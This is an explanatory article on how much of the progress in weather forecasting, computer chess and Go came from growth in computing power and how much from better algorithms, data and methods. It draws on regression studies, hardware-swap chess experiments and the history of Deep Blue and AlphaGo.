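# Which AI and scientific capabilities grow with computing power, and which need other advances

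## How to measure what computing power contributed

AI and much of science have advanced as the price of computing has fallen over decades. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a microchip would double every year or two. Chipmakers have mostly met or beaten that prediction since the 1970s, according to MIT News' *Q&A* with the researcher Neil Thompson. Over the same period, programs overtook the best human players at chess and Go, weather forecasts reached days further ahead, and software began to predict the shapes of proteins and write fluent prose. People who forecast AI's future often assume from this pattern that more computing will bring more progress by itself.

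Faster computers account for much of the progress in some fields. In others, the advance came from a new instrument, a mathematical idea or decades of data collection, and faster computers alone would have changed little. These contributions are hard to separate because they tend to improve in the same years and each makes the others more useful.

### Terms, and four things that run together

Compute means the number of arithmetic operations a computation uses, or the capacity of hardware to perform them. Engineers often state capacity in gigaflops, or billions of operations per second. Training compute is what developers use to build a system, and test-time compute is what the system uses each time it acts or answers. A neural network, a program whose behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training, may need a great deal of compute to train and very little to run.

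Compute grows when hardware gets cheaper, so that the same budget buys more operations, or when someone decides to spend more. Forecasters need to know which caused the growth, because falling prices benefit everyone and can continue for decades, while a rising budget eventually reaches a limit.

Results can also improve while compute stays the same. If the cause is a better method, researchers call it algorithmic progress. They often express it as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow for the old method to match the new one. If a new program does on one machine what the old one did on ten, its compute-equivalent gain is ten. Researchers use the same measure for language models. Better data and better instruments are a separate source of improvement. A forecasting center that gets readings from a new satellite can issue better forecasts without a faster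 computer.

In games, search means working out the consequences of possible moves before choosing one, and self-play means training a system on games it plays against itself. In a game with hidden information, such as poker, one player knows facts about the state of the game that another does not. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76%, with a draw counting as half a win.

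Here, understanding a system means having an explanation that people can check of why it behaves as it does and how it would respond to untried changes. A model can predict the system's behavior very well without providing such an explanation.

### Three shapes of return

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tried to measure the contribution of compute directly. They collected records of performance and compute in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Most earlier economic studies had counted dollars spent on information technology, which is a poor measure when a dollar buys more operations every year. Thompson and his co-authors counted the operations, and for each field they fitted a straight line of this form:

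performance = a + b × log10(compute)

The logarithm counts factors of ten, so b is how much performance rises with each tenfold increase in compute. Going from one machine to ten adds as much as going from a million to ten million. This pattern is called logarithmic returns, and under it steady progress needs exponential growth in compute.

For weather, the measure is the average error in high and low temperature forecasts by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The error in three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 degrees in 2017. The fitted line, based on 22 observations, is error = 5.00 − 0.33 × log10(compute), with compute in gigaflops. A tenfold increase in compute is associated with a reduction in error of about a third of a degree, and a doubling with a reduction of about a tenth of a degree.

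Economists usually assume a power law instead, performance = A × compute^γ, in which each tenfold increase in compute multiplies performance by a fixed factor rather than adding a fixed amount. Thompson and colleagues fitted this form too. For the three-day error, γ is about −0.036, so ten times the compute removes about 8% of the remaining error. They present the logarithmic pattern as their finding, but the two forms fit the weather record almost equally well. The logarithmic form accounts for 94% of the variation in three-day error, and the power law accounts for 92% of the variation in the logarithm of that error.

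A curve may also level off. A ceiling is the level a method approaches however much compute it receives. For a quantity like error, where less is better, this level is called a floor. The table extends all three shapes forward from 2017. The first two error columns use the fitted slopes. The last is invented for illustration and assumes that the method can never get below 2 degrees, with error = 2 + 10^(−0.07n) after n further tenfold increases in compute.

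| Compute relative to 2017 | Logarithmic line | Power law | Curve with a floor at 2°F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 3.0°F | 3.0°F | 3.0°F |
| 1,000 times | 2.0°F | 2.3°F | 2.6°F |
| 1 billion times | 0.0°F | 1.4°F | 2.2°F |

The logarithmic line reaches zero error after about nine more tenfold increases and then turns negative, which is impossible. The line can fit a long stretch of past results, but actual error must depart from it at some point, and a good past fit does little to show where.

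### What compute bought in weather forecasting

A traditional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and applies the equations of fluid motion and heat to each box in short time steps. It uses approximate formulas for clouds, turbulence and other processes smaller than a box. Smaller boxes leave less to approximation, but doubling the resolution in three dimensions takes eight times the compute. At the historical rate, an eightfold increase in compute goes with an improvement of about 0.3 degrees in the three-day forecast.

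The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) shrank the boxes in its weather model from 210 kilometers wide in 1979 to 9 kilometers in 2016. Thompson and colleagues report that a common goal in the field, 1-kilometer boxes with 200 vertical levels and 100 variables, would need about 2,000 times more compute. Forecasters also run ensembles, in which they repeat the same model many times from slightly different starting points to see how far the outcomes spread. This can multiply the compute needed by another 50 to 100.

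Computing power was one of several things that improved weather forecasts. In *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) found that forecasts three to ten days ahead had gained about one day of range per decade. They traced the largest gains to better formulas for small-scale processes, ensembles, and better estimates of the atmosphere's state at the start of the forecast. Those estimates come from data assimilation, which combines millions of scattered observations with a recent short forecast. The leading technique, 4D-Var, took more than ten years to develop and put into use.

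Their record contains something close to a natural experiment. Forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere used to be clearly worse than those for the Northern. Around 1999 the gap nearly closed, and Bauer and his co-authors credit satellite data together with the variational methods that could exploit them. A global model forecasts both hemispheres on the same computer, so faster hardware by itself cannot explain why one caught up with the other. (The new methods did need powerful computers to run, so compute was not irrelevant even here.)

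The atmosphere is also chaotic. Nobody can measure its present state exactly, and *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions* (2017) describes how a small error in the starting state grows until the forecast differs from reality as much as two randomly chosen weather situations differ from each other. If errors always doubled in the same number of days, making the starting error ten times smaller would extend the forecast by a bit more than three doubling times, and each further tenfold reduction would extend it by the same amount, without limit.

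In the real atmosphere, very small errors grow faster than larger ones because they affect small, fast motions. Each further improvement in the starting state therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before, and the total approaches a finite limit. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, call this the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary sensitivity to small changes. Zhang, Emanuel and colleagues (2019), in *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?*, put the practical limit for day-to-day weather at around 10 days and estimated that cutting the initial error tenfold would add at most five more. Their simulations suggest that a limit remains even with a nearly perfect model and a nearly perfect starting state. If so, more computing power cannot remove it.

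Researchers disagree about exactly where the horizon lies. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) ran GraphCast, a neural-network weather model, from a standard starting state. They compared the result with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated the process. This cut the ten-day error by an average of 86% across 732 start times in 2020. In a subset tuned over a longer window, some skill lasted beyond 30 days.

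But the procedure requires knowing the future weather, so it can't yet be used for forecasting. Giving the same adjusted states to a different network, Pangu-Weather, reduced the error by 21% at best, which suggests that much of the adjustment was compensating for GraphCast's own faults. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent AI weather models and found that errors spread to larger scales as they should, but very small errors grew too slowly at first. A model with that defect may be unreliable for estimating the atmosphere's own predictability limit.

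These networks forecast very well, though, and they have changed how accuracy depends on compute. ECMWF's version, in operation since February 2025, beats physics-based models by up to 20% on some measures and uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast, according to ECMWF (2025). NOAA followed in December with a model that produces a 16-day forecast with 0.3% of the computing its conventional model needs, TechSpot reported. Even if the new NOAA model's forecasts were only as good as the conventional model's, this would be a compute-equivalent gain of more than 300 in test-time compute.

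The figure leaves out training. Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues (2026) included it in *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models* and still estimated that, over a year of use, the networks consume 21 to 1,273 times less energy than a physics-based model.

The gains in AI weather forecasting came largely from a new way to use old data. As *GraphCast* (2022) explains, traditional forecasting becomes more accurate with more compute but cannot directly use historical weather data to improve the model. Neural networks can. They train on about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model. The compute used to produce this reconstruction is not counted as part of the AI forecast's compute.

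ECMWF's network also starts each forecast from the same estimate of the atmosphere as the physics-based model, and that estimate is built with around 60 million observations. The dependence on this estimate may weaken. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an experimental system, now moving into real time, that still needs observations but forecasts directly from them, without such an estimate.

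More computation at run time can even make these forecasts worse. Pangu-Weather has four networks, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the 24-hour and 1-hour networks separately, the 24-hour network stayed skillful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for 2.0 days, although the 1-hour network takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period. They argue that coarse training data let a network learn the average effect of small, fast motions without reproducing the rapid error growth those motions cause.

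### Why "the share due to hardware" has no single value

Suppose someone tests two versions of a game-playing program on two machines and gets these ratings, which are invented:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 1000 | 1200 |
| New program | 1600 | 2000 |

The total gain is 1,000 points. Upgrading the machine first adds 200 points, so hardware accounts for 20% of the gain and the program for the remaining 800 points. Upgrading the program first adds 600 points, which leaves 400, or 40%, for hardware. Both calculations are correct. They differ by 200 points because the new program makes better use of the new machine, a gain that requires both upgrades.

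Averaging the two orders gives hardware a 30% share, but this is an accounting convention. Counting what would be lost without each improvement gives 40% for hardware and 80% for software, which add up to 120%.

Two causes can also overlap. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, improved GraphCast's forecasts in hindsight by correcting either the starting state or the model. Each correction alone brought a similar improvement, as did a range of mixtures of the two. Whichever correction is applied first therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement. They then brought in new evidence by accepting a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. Under that rule, the gap between the two models' gains from the same starting states narrowed from 64% to 10%, while GraphCast's total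 improvement stayed about the same.

People easily mistake the share of variation that a regression explains for the share of progress that compute caused. Thompson and colleagues report that compute explains between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance across their five fields. But if a program steadily gains 20 points a year from faster machines and 80 from better methods, its rating plotted against the logarithm of compute forms a perfect line. Compute then "explains" 100% of the variation, and the slope is five times what hardware alone would deliver. Whenever compute and methods improve together, the regression attributes the methods' contribution to compute. Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that their estimate implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use the extra power.

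The paper's appendix has a tougher test that relates changes in performance from one observation to the next to changes in compute. For three-day forecasts, the share of variation explained by compute drops from 94% to 37%. For forecasts four to seven days ahead, the relation is no longer statistically significant, and in chess the share falls to 3%. These results do not show that compute was unimportant, because forecasters need time to exploit a new machine and short-term changes are noisy.

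Experiments that hold the method fixed give better evidence of cause. Before buying a faster computer, NOAA can test whether more compute would improve a forecast by letting a calculation that must normally finish in one hour run for two. These tests show that compute helps at the margin, but they cannot determine how much of 45 years of progress came from it.

An older estimate attributed a larger share of progress to algorithms. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) cites a 2013 study of six fields by Katja Grace, which found that gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. If the two gains add up to the total, hardware's share is between half and two-thirds. AI Impacts had low confidence in the estimate, which predates most of modern machine learning.

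### "The Bitter Lesson" and the reply to it

The best-known case for compute is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay in which the AI researcher Richard Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective." He argued that most researchers work as if the compute available to them were constant, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more compute becomes available, and methods that can use it perform better. One of his examples is chess. Sutton recalls that the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.

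The main reply is that somebody had to invent those general methods. Running an old program on a faster machine is rarely enough. Thompson told MIT News that weather forecasters had to keep redesigning their algorithms to use 10 or 100 times more computing power. He thinks progress still takes much human ingenuity, but that a lot of that ingenuity goes into making use of bigger machines.

The reply does not really contradict Sutton, whose claim is about which methods win, not how much credit hardware deserves. In the invented ratings above, the new machine adds 200 points to the old program and 400 to the new one. Sutton's advice amounts to looking for programs like the new one, which gain more from better hardware. According to the reply, finding such a program is itself an advance, and falling chip prices do not guarantee that it will happen on time.

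Weather forecasting provides evidence for both sides. Neural networks trained on data now beat hand-built physics models on many measures, much as Sutton would expect. But nearly trillionfold growth in compute over several decades also improved forecasts from the physics models, which rely heavily on human knowledge, and the networks were trained on reconstructions of past weather that those models helped produce. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) republished Sutton's essay and agreed that compute plus general methods keeps winning, but asked for which range of problems this holds.

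The argument also depends on the falling cost of computation, which Sutton gives as the ultimate reason for his lesson. Thompson and colleagues warn that this cost is falling more slowly. If each tenfold increase in compute yields a third of a degree of improvement and computing stops getting cheaper, the next third of a degree will require a machine that costs ten times as much.

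## Chess: old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones

Changing the computer while keeping everything else the same is hard in weather forecasting but easy in chess. Old programs still run on new computers, new programs can be slowed to imitate old computers, and Elo ratings put the results on roughly the same scale. Enthusiasts who ran such tests credit faster machines with between a fifth and a half of the progress. Thompson and colleagues, working from the historical record, found that computing power explains 88% of the variation in ratings.

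### How a chess program chooses a move

A traditional chess program searches through its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. At some depth it stops and scores each final position, for example by counting the pieces each side has left. It then passes the scores back through the moves, keeping the highest available score when White is to move and the lowest when Black is, on the assumption that Black will pick whatever is worst for White. Programmers call this procedure minimax. It works because both players see the whole board. In Fog of War chess, a variant that hides much of the opponent's position, the program could not list the opponent's possible replies.

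The scores are only estimates, and looking further ahead corrects some of their mistakes. A program that stops searching just after its queen captures a pawn will count the capture as a gain of one pawn. If it searches one move further, it may find that the opponent can take the queen.

Programmers measure depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one player. A chess position has about 35 possible moves on average, so looking two plies ahead means 35 × 35 = 1,225 final positions, and four plies means 1.5 million. Each further ply multiplies the number of positions by 35, so a computer that is ten times faster can search only about two-thirds of a ply deeper in the same time.

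Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer with much less work. Suppose the program has established that move A leaves White no worse than level. It turns to move B and finds that Black's first reply wins White's queen. Move B is already worse than A, so the program can skip Black's other 34 replies. The savings are largest when the program happens to try the best moves first. In that case, with b moves in each position and a depth of d plies, the number of final positions it must examine is

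b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets round d/2 up and down. This is roughly b^(d/2) instead of b^d. The exponent halves because the program has to consider all the moves of one side but needs only one good answer to each.

| Depth in plies | All final positions | Best case with alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3.0 million |
| 12 | 3.4 billion billion | 3.7 billion |

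At eight plies, alpha-beta's compute-equivalent gain is as much as 750,000, and it grows with depth. A faster chip multiplies the number of positions a program can search by a fixed factor, but alpha-beta roughly doubles the depth the program can reach on any chip.

Real programs come close to the best case. They search one ply deep, then two, then three, each time starting with the move that looked best in the previous search. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) found that when a chess program could skip the remaining moves in a position, it could do so after trying only one move about 90% of the time or more. Programs also remember positions they have already searched, since different move orders often lead to the same position. In a nine-ply chess search, this reduces the smallest possible tree to a quarter of the size. Several programs of that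 period searched only 1.2 to 2.2 times as many positions as the supposed minimum, although the paper showed that the true minimum is lower.

### Deep Blue and the case for hardware

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5 to 2.5. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), written by three of the machine's builders, describes 480 special-purpose chess chips controlled by a 30-processor computer. In its longer searches during the match, the machine examined an average of 126 million positions per second. In three minutes it could search every line of play to an average depth of 12.2 plies, and it followed forcing sequences further.

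These figures fit the formula well. At that speed, a three-minute search covers about 23 billion positions. In the best case, alpha-beta needs 3.7 billion positions for twelve plies and 66 billion for thirteen. Without pruning, 23 billion positions would cover fewer than seven plies.

When the Deep Blue team planned the hardware, they expected each tenfold increase in speed to add 200 Elo points, according to Thompson and colleagues, whose own regression gives a similar number. Across 31 observations, from a 1957 program to the 2019 computer championship, Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in compute was associated with 242 more points. They measured compute as positions examined per second, so a program that spends longer judging each position counts as using less compute, even if it performs just as many operations.

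Deep Blue's builders did not rely on speed alone. An earlier version, which searched 50 to 100 million positions per second, lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. For the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chips. But they had concluded that the machine already searched well enough, and they spent most of their time on the evaluation function, which scores positions. It grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000, some of them added in response to specific problems in the 1996 games. By the team's rule of 200 rating points per tenfold increase in speed, the extra speed was worth only about 20 to 80 points.

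In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) called speed important but secondary in the chips' design. He also thought that a redesigned chip, searching about 30 million positions per second, might let a desktop computer beat the world champion. Desktop computers later reached that level without such a chip, because programmers found ways to skip most of the positions.

The effects of faster hardware and better programs are hard to separate in the historical record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes steady growth in the top rating on a Swedish list of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, with one notable jump in 2008 equal to about four years of normal progress. That year, the list's testers moved some programs to a faster computer, and a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, also appeared.

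### Moving programs between machines

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a writer on the forum LessWrong who goes by Hippke ran experiments to separate the effects of faster machines and better programs. Hippke took Stockfish 8, the 2016 version of a free, open-source chess program, and limited how many positions it could examine. The slowed-down copies played thousands of games against each other and against older programs. Stockfish 8 fell to Kasparov's level, which Hippke set at an Elo rating of 2850, when it ran about as fast as it would on a 100 MHz Intel 486. That desktop processor dates from 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

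Hippke published the details in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). The starting point was a rating of 3302 at 17.5 million positions per move. Hippke halved the thinking time, measured how many points the slower copy lost to the faster one, and repeated this twelve times. Every third step looks like this:

| Positions per move | Rating | Points lost from the row above |
|---|---|---|
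| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 2.2 million | 3240 | 62 |
| 273,000 | 3030 | 210 |
| 34,000 | 2716 | 314 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 813 |

On this scale, Stockfish 8 needs to examine roughly 80,000 positions per move to match Kasparov. Deep Blue examined about 23 billion, more than 200,000 times as many, though the two programs count and judge positions differently.

The 1994 date is less certain. It moved to about 1997 when Hippke replaced the first experiment's general measure of processor speed with measured Stockfish speeds. For games at tournament pace, the true date may be earlier than 1997. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 ran Stockfish 8 at 6,200 positions per second, or 1.1 million in three minutes, which gives the program a rating of about 3200. On either of Hippke's dates, the better program would have reached Kasparov's level many years before the actual PC programs, which did so only around 2006.

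The reverse experiment puts an old program on a new machine. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish over that period. With eight times the compute, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points, half of the 379 that separated the two versions on an independent rating list. It needed about 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13. Eight years of programming therefore had a compute-equivalent gain of about 32, compared with 8 from hardware.

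Hippke concluded that compute explains 30% to 50% of the progress, but the upper figure is probably too high. The rating list, CCRL (2026), scales thinking time to a standard processor. If it did so for both versions, the 379-point difference between them comes from software alone, and the 189 points from a faster machine should be added to it. Hardware's share would then be about a third of the total.

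Hippke also tested a much older program, Rebel 6, which had a rating of 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium in the 1990s. In a first attempt, it lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish, which shows that it was weaker but not by how much. Hippke then ran 1,911 games between Rebel and Stockfish 13, with both programs on the same modern hardware. Rebel drew 18 and lost the rest.

That result places Rebel 941 points below Stockfish 13, at about 2689, so roughly 200 times more compute had added 274 points. The total gap between Rebel on its old Pentium and Stockfish 13 on a modern machine was 1,215 points, and hardware accounts for 23% of it. With the match's margin of error of 63 points either way, that share ranges from 17% to 28%. Hardware would probably account for more of the gap if the software were upgraded first, since Stockfish 8 gained about 430 points over the same range of compute.

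Albert Silver, an editor at the chess software company ChessBase, had tried something similar after hearing two strong players insist that all recent progress came from faster computers. In *Komodo 8* (2014), he describes running Komodo, that year's top program, on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a leading program from 2006, on a desktop computer about 50 times faster. Komodo won four games and drew two. Six games is a very small sample, and ChessBase was selling Komodo, but a 5–1 score against a program on a computer 50 times faster is hard to explain if programs had not improved.

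### Why 88% and 23% can both be right

The 88% comes from a regression that also attributes to compute the gains from better methods introduced in the same years. The 23% is based on how much one old program improved when only its computer changed. Rebel gained about 120 points per tenfold increase in compute, about half the 242 points in the historical record.

Hardware's share also shrinks as the comparison covers more years. Hippke estimates it at about 50% over ten years and 22% over 25. An old program gains a lot from the first few doublings of speed and less from each later one, while programmers keep finding improvements that it lacks. *Time odds matches* reports similarly shrinking gains for Komodo Dragon 2.5, which gained 55 points when its time went from one second to two, then 47, 44 and 34 points from the next three doublings. In *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of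 nodes*, which drew on more than 110,000 games, the gain per doubling eventually fell almost to zero.

Measuring progress in compute instead of Elo gives another split between hardware and software. Hippke found that Stockfish 13 could match Rebel with about 1/800 of the positions per move, so software contributed a factor of 800, while hardware contributed a factor of 200. In factors of ten, that is 2.9 for software and 2.3 for hardware, which gives hardware 44% of the total. This comparison is better for forecasting how much compute a task will need, because the Elo shares depend on how quickly returns diminish.

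It is uncertain how quickly the gains from more compute diminish. In Hippke's experiment, the last eightfold increase in compute added only 62 points to Stockfish 8. But *Useful data*, a page of test results from the Stockfish project, reports an older test in which eight times the thinking time added 218 points. Hippke used only about 100 games for each of the first steps. The gains also differ between programs. In a similar experiment, Houdini 3 gained more than 70 points per doubling up to about 4 million positions per move, compared with about 1 million for Stockfish 8.

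Another weakness of the experiments is that most of the games were very fast, and the Rebel match allowed about two seconds per move. Fast games may understate what better software contributes. In *Useful data*, Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as much time to equal Stockfish 17 when each side starts with ten seconds, and about 16 times as much when each side starts with a minute.

Games between versions of the same program also exaggerate differences in strength. Stockfish's own tests found a gap of 631 points between versions 3 and 13, compared with 379 on the independent list. The Rebel calculation combines a rating from the Swedish list with one from CCRL. If the two scales differ by 100 points, the 274 points attributed to hardware could be 174 or 374.

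Finally, developers tune programs for the computers they have. Nobody tuned Rebel to make use of 17 million positions per move, or Stockfish to run on a 486. Rebel's author would presumably have written it differently for a modern machine. The playing strength this would have added counts in the experiment as a contribution from software, although much of the programming would have consisted of adapting to better hardware.

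### Fewer positions, better judged

Alpha-beta pruning skips only moves that cannot change the result of the search. Modern programs also skip moves that merely look bad. They search other doubtful moves to a reduced depth and extend the search for important ones, such as checks. The Stockfish project's FAQ gives an average of about 1.5 moves per ply for Stockfish 15.1 in deep searches, compared with about 6 for perfect alpha-beta pruning. As a result, Stockfish sometimes misses a short checkmate that a plain minimax search would find.

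The other major change was in how programs score positions. In 2020 Stockfish 12 added a small neural network to its evaluation function, and Doggers reported a gain of 130 Elo points in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. *Useful data* also records a tournament between versions on equal hardware, in which version 12 rated about 174 points higher than version 11. The four releases before version 12 had added 231 points in total.

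The network has to be fast because the search uses it millions of times. It scores a position in less than a millionth of a second on an ordinary processor. A move changes only a few squares, so the program updates part of its previous calculation instead of starting again. When the developers turned this shortcut off, Stockfish ran 46% slower and lost about 68 points.

At first the network worked alongside handwritten rules, but Stockfish's developers removed those rules altogether in version 16.1. Deep Blue's team had spent most of a year adjusting thousands of features by hand, and a trained network now does that job better. Sutton described this kind of outcome, though people still design the search around the network.

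Training Stockfish's neural network takes compute that the experiments above leave out. In 2021, the developers could train a good network in a couple of hours on a graphics processor. They have since used far more data. Version 18 used over 100 billion positions with evaluations from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that, like DeepMind's AlphaZero, learned chess through self-play. Version 19 used hundreds of billions. The developers give no total for the compute, and a full count would have to include Leela's training. According to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026), they changed the training method in August 2026 mainly to use fewer resources.

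Testing also uses compute. A 1% increase in speed is worth only about two Elo points in very fast games, and measuring such a small difference takes tens of thousands of games, which the project runs on volunteers' computers. Some of the progress credited to software therefore came from compute used before the game began. This is also true of the Rebel experiment, because Stockfish 13 already had a neural network.

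### Strength and draws in 2026

Stockfish is still improving. Version 18, from January 2026, was up to 46 points stronger than version 17, and version 19, from September, added up to 44 more. On the fastest hardware, version 18 can search over 500 million positions per second, about four times Deep Blue's average. Chess programs long ago stopped needing extra compute to beat people. Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, which had no neural network, would match the human champion on a four-core processor with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time.

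Draws now limit what the best programs can gain from more computing power when they play each other. Nearly every game between top programs of similar strength ends in a draw if it starts from a balanced opening, especially when they have plenty of time. Testers therefore often start games from positions that give one side a clear advantage, and each program plays both sides.

The choice of opening strongly affects the ratings. *Useful data* reports that in one-minute games with equal time, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 164 points from unbalanced openings but by only 72 from more balanced ones. When Stockfish 14 got eight times as long, its deficit in the balanced games shrank to 7 points, and about 92% of the paired games ended level. More compute cannot turn a draw into a win if neither side makes a losing mistake.

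Tournament results also show the effect of the openings. In the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship in early 2019, 81 of 100 games were draws. In the 2026 final, Stockfish beat a newcomer called Reckless by 59 to 41, with 36 draws, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. The programs had become much stronger in those seven years, so the drop most likely came from the organizers choosing more lopsided starting positions.

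## Go: better search, learned judgement and a surviving weakness

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. Stones never move, but a player captures a group by surrounding it completely, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. It took 19 years, and faster computers alone would not have been enough.

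### Why the chess recipe failed

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the number of legal Go positions at about 10^170. A Go position has roughly 250 possible moves, compared with about 35 in chess, so looking four plies ahead means 3.9 billion final positions in Go and 1.5 million in chess. Alpha-beta pruning would help, but a program that examined 23 billion positions, as Deep Blue could in three minutes, would reach only about eight plies in Go even with perfect pruning, compared with twelve in chess.

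Scoring the final positions was just as hard. A chess program can get a rough score by counting pieces. In Go, all stones are worth the same and players rarely capture any, so the score depends on which groups will survive and who will end up with each area. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), nobody managed to write successful rules for scoring this. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gave the same two reasons for the game's difficulty.

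Amateur Go ranks run from 30 kyu, for beginners, up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan up to 7 dan. GNU Go, a program built on handwritten rules, played at around 10 kyu.

### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006 researchers found a way to do without scoring rules. Monte Carlo tree search takes a position and returns a move, and it judges moves by how often they lead to a win in random games. It builds up a tree of possible moves by repeating four steps thousands of times:

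1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves in the tree until reaching a position with an untried move.
2. Add that move to the tree.
3. Play random moves until the game ends and the rules decide who won. This is called a playout.
4. Update the count of wins and visits for every move along the path.

A common formula for "most promising" is

w/n + C × √(ln N / n)

where w is a move's wins, n is its visits, N is the number of visits to the position before it, and C is a constant. The first term favors moves that have done well, and the second favors moves the program has hardly tried. Suppose N is 100 and C is 1. A move with 36 wins from 60 visits scores 0.60 + 0.28 = 0.88, and a move with 4 wins from 10 visits scores 0.40 + 0.68 = 1.08. The program explores the second move next, although it has won less often. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most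 visits.

Chess programmers had avoided skipping moves on such loose evidence, because a harmless-looking move can set up an attack many moves later. But the formula's inventors proved that with enough playouts the search converges on the same answer as minimax. It also worked much better in Go. Plaat reports that programs rose to 2 or 3 dan within a few years. They then stalled at 4 or 5 dan, below professional strength, despite years of work on improvements.

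### Networks that propose and judge

AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, added two neural networks to the search. Both take a board position as input. The policy network gives a probability for each possible move, which the search uses to choose which moves to explore. The value network estimates who will win, so the search can score a position without playing the game to the end.

The policy network first learned by imitating human games from an online server. It predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier attempt, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022). AlphaGo also kept the playouts. The value network alone reached a rating of about 2,200 and the playouts alone about 2,400, while the full program came close to 3,000. The best earlier program was rated slightly below 2,000. AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol,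 one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in 2016. Experts had expected this to take at least another decade.

AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and used no human games and no playouts. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a single network that takes only the stones on the board as input and outputs move probabilities and a predicted winner. The network starts untrained, and the program plays against itself. At each move, the program uses the network's estimates to guide a search, and the search's visit counts usually point to better moves than the network's own move probabilities. The network then trains to predict those visit counts and the winner of the game. The improved network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats.

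After three days of this, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. It ran on 4 of Google's AI chips, while the older program used 48. A successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi in the same way. DeepMind changed little besides the network's input and output layers, and AlphaZero beat the leading programs in chess, shogi and Go.

### How much came from compute

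Thompson and colleagues fitted the same kind of line to Go as to chess, using 104 observations since 1990. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with 246 more Elo points, nearly the same as the 242 in chess. The similarity may be a coincidence, because they measured compute in operations per second for Go and in positions per second for chess.

Compute explains only 49% of the variation in Go ratings, compared with 88% in chess. A typical Go program's rating is about 400 points above or below the trend line, which is the difference the trend predicts for a fortyfold change in compute. This suggests that programs with similar hardware used very different methods, as expected in a field that replaced its basic approach twice in about ten years. Some of the scatter is probably measurement error, since the researchers worked out many ratings from the ranks of human opponents and the size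 of any head start.

Compute still mattered a great deal. Thompson and his co-authors roughly estimate that AlphaGo used at least 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee Sedol as Deep Blue had used against Kasparov. But the computing power of Go programs had been doubling about every year since 1990, including the years when Monte Carlo programs made little progress.

Without search, AlphaGo Zero plays the move its network rates highest, and it is about 2,000 Elo points weaker. At that gap, the weaker side should score about one point in 100,000 games. The full program was rated just over 5,000, so the network alone was rated near 3,000, roughly level with the 2015 version of AlphaGo using search.

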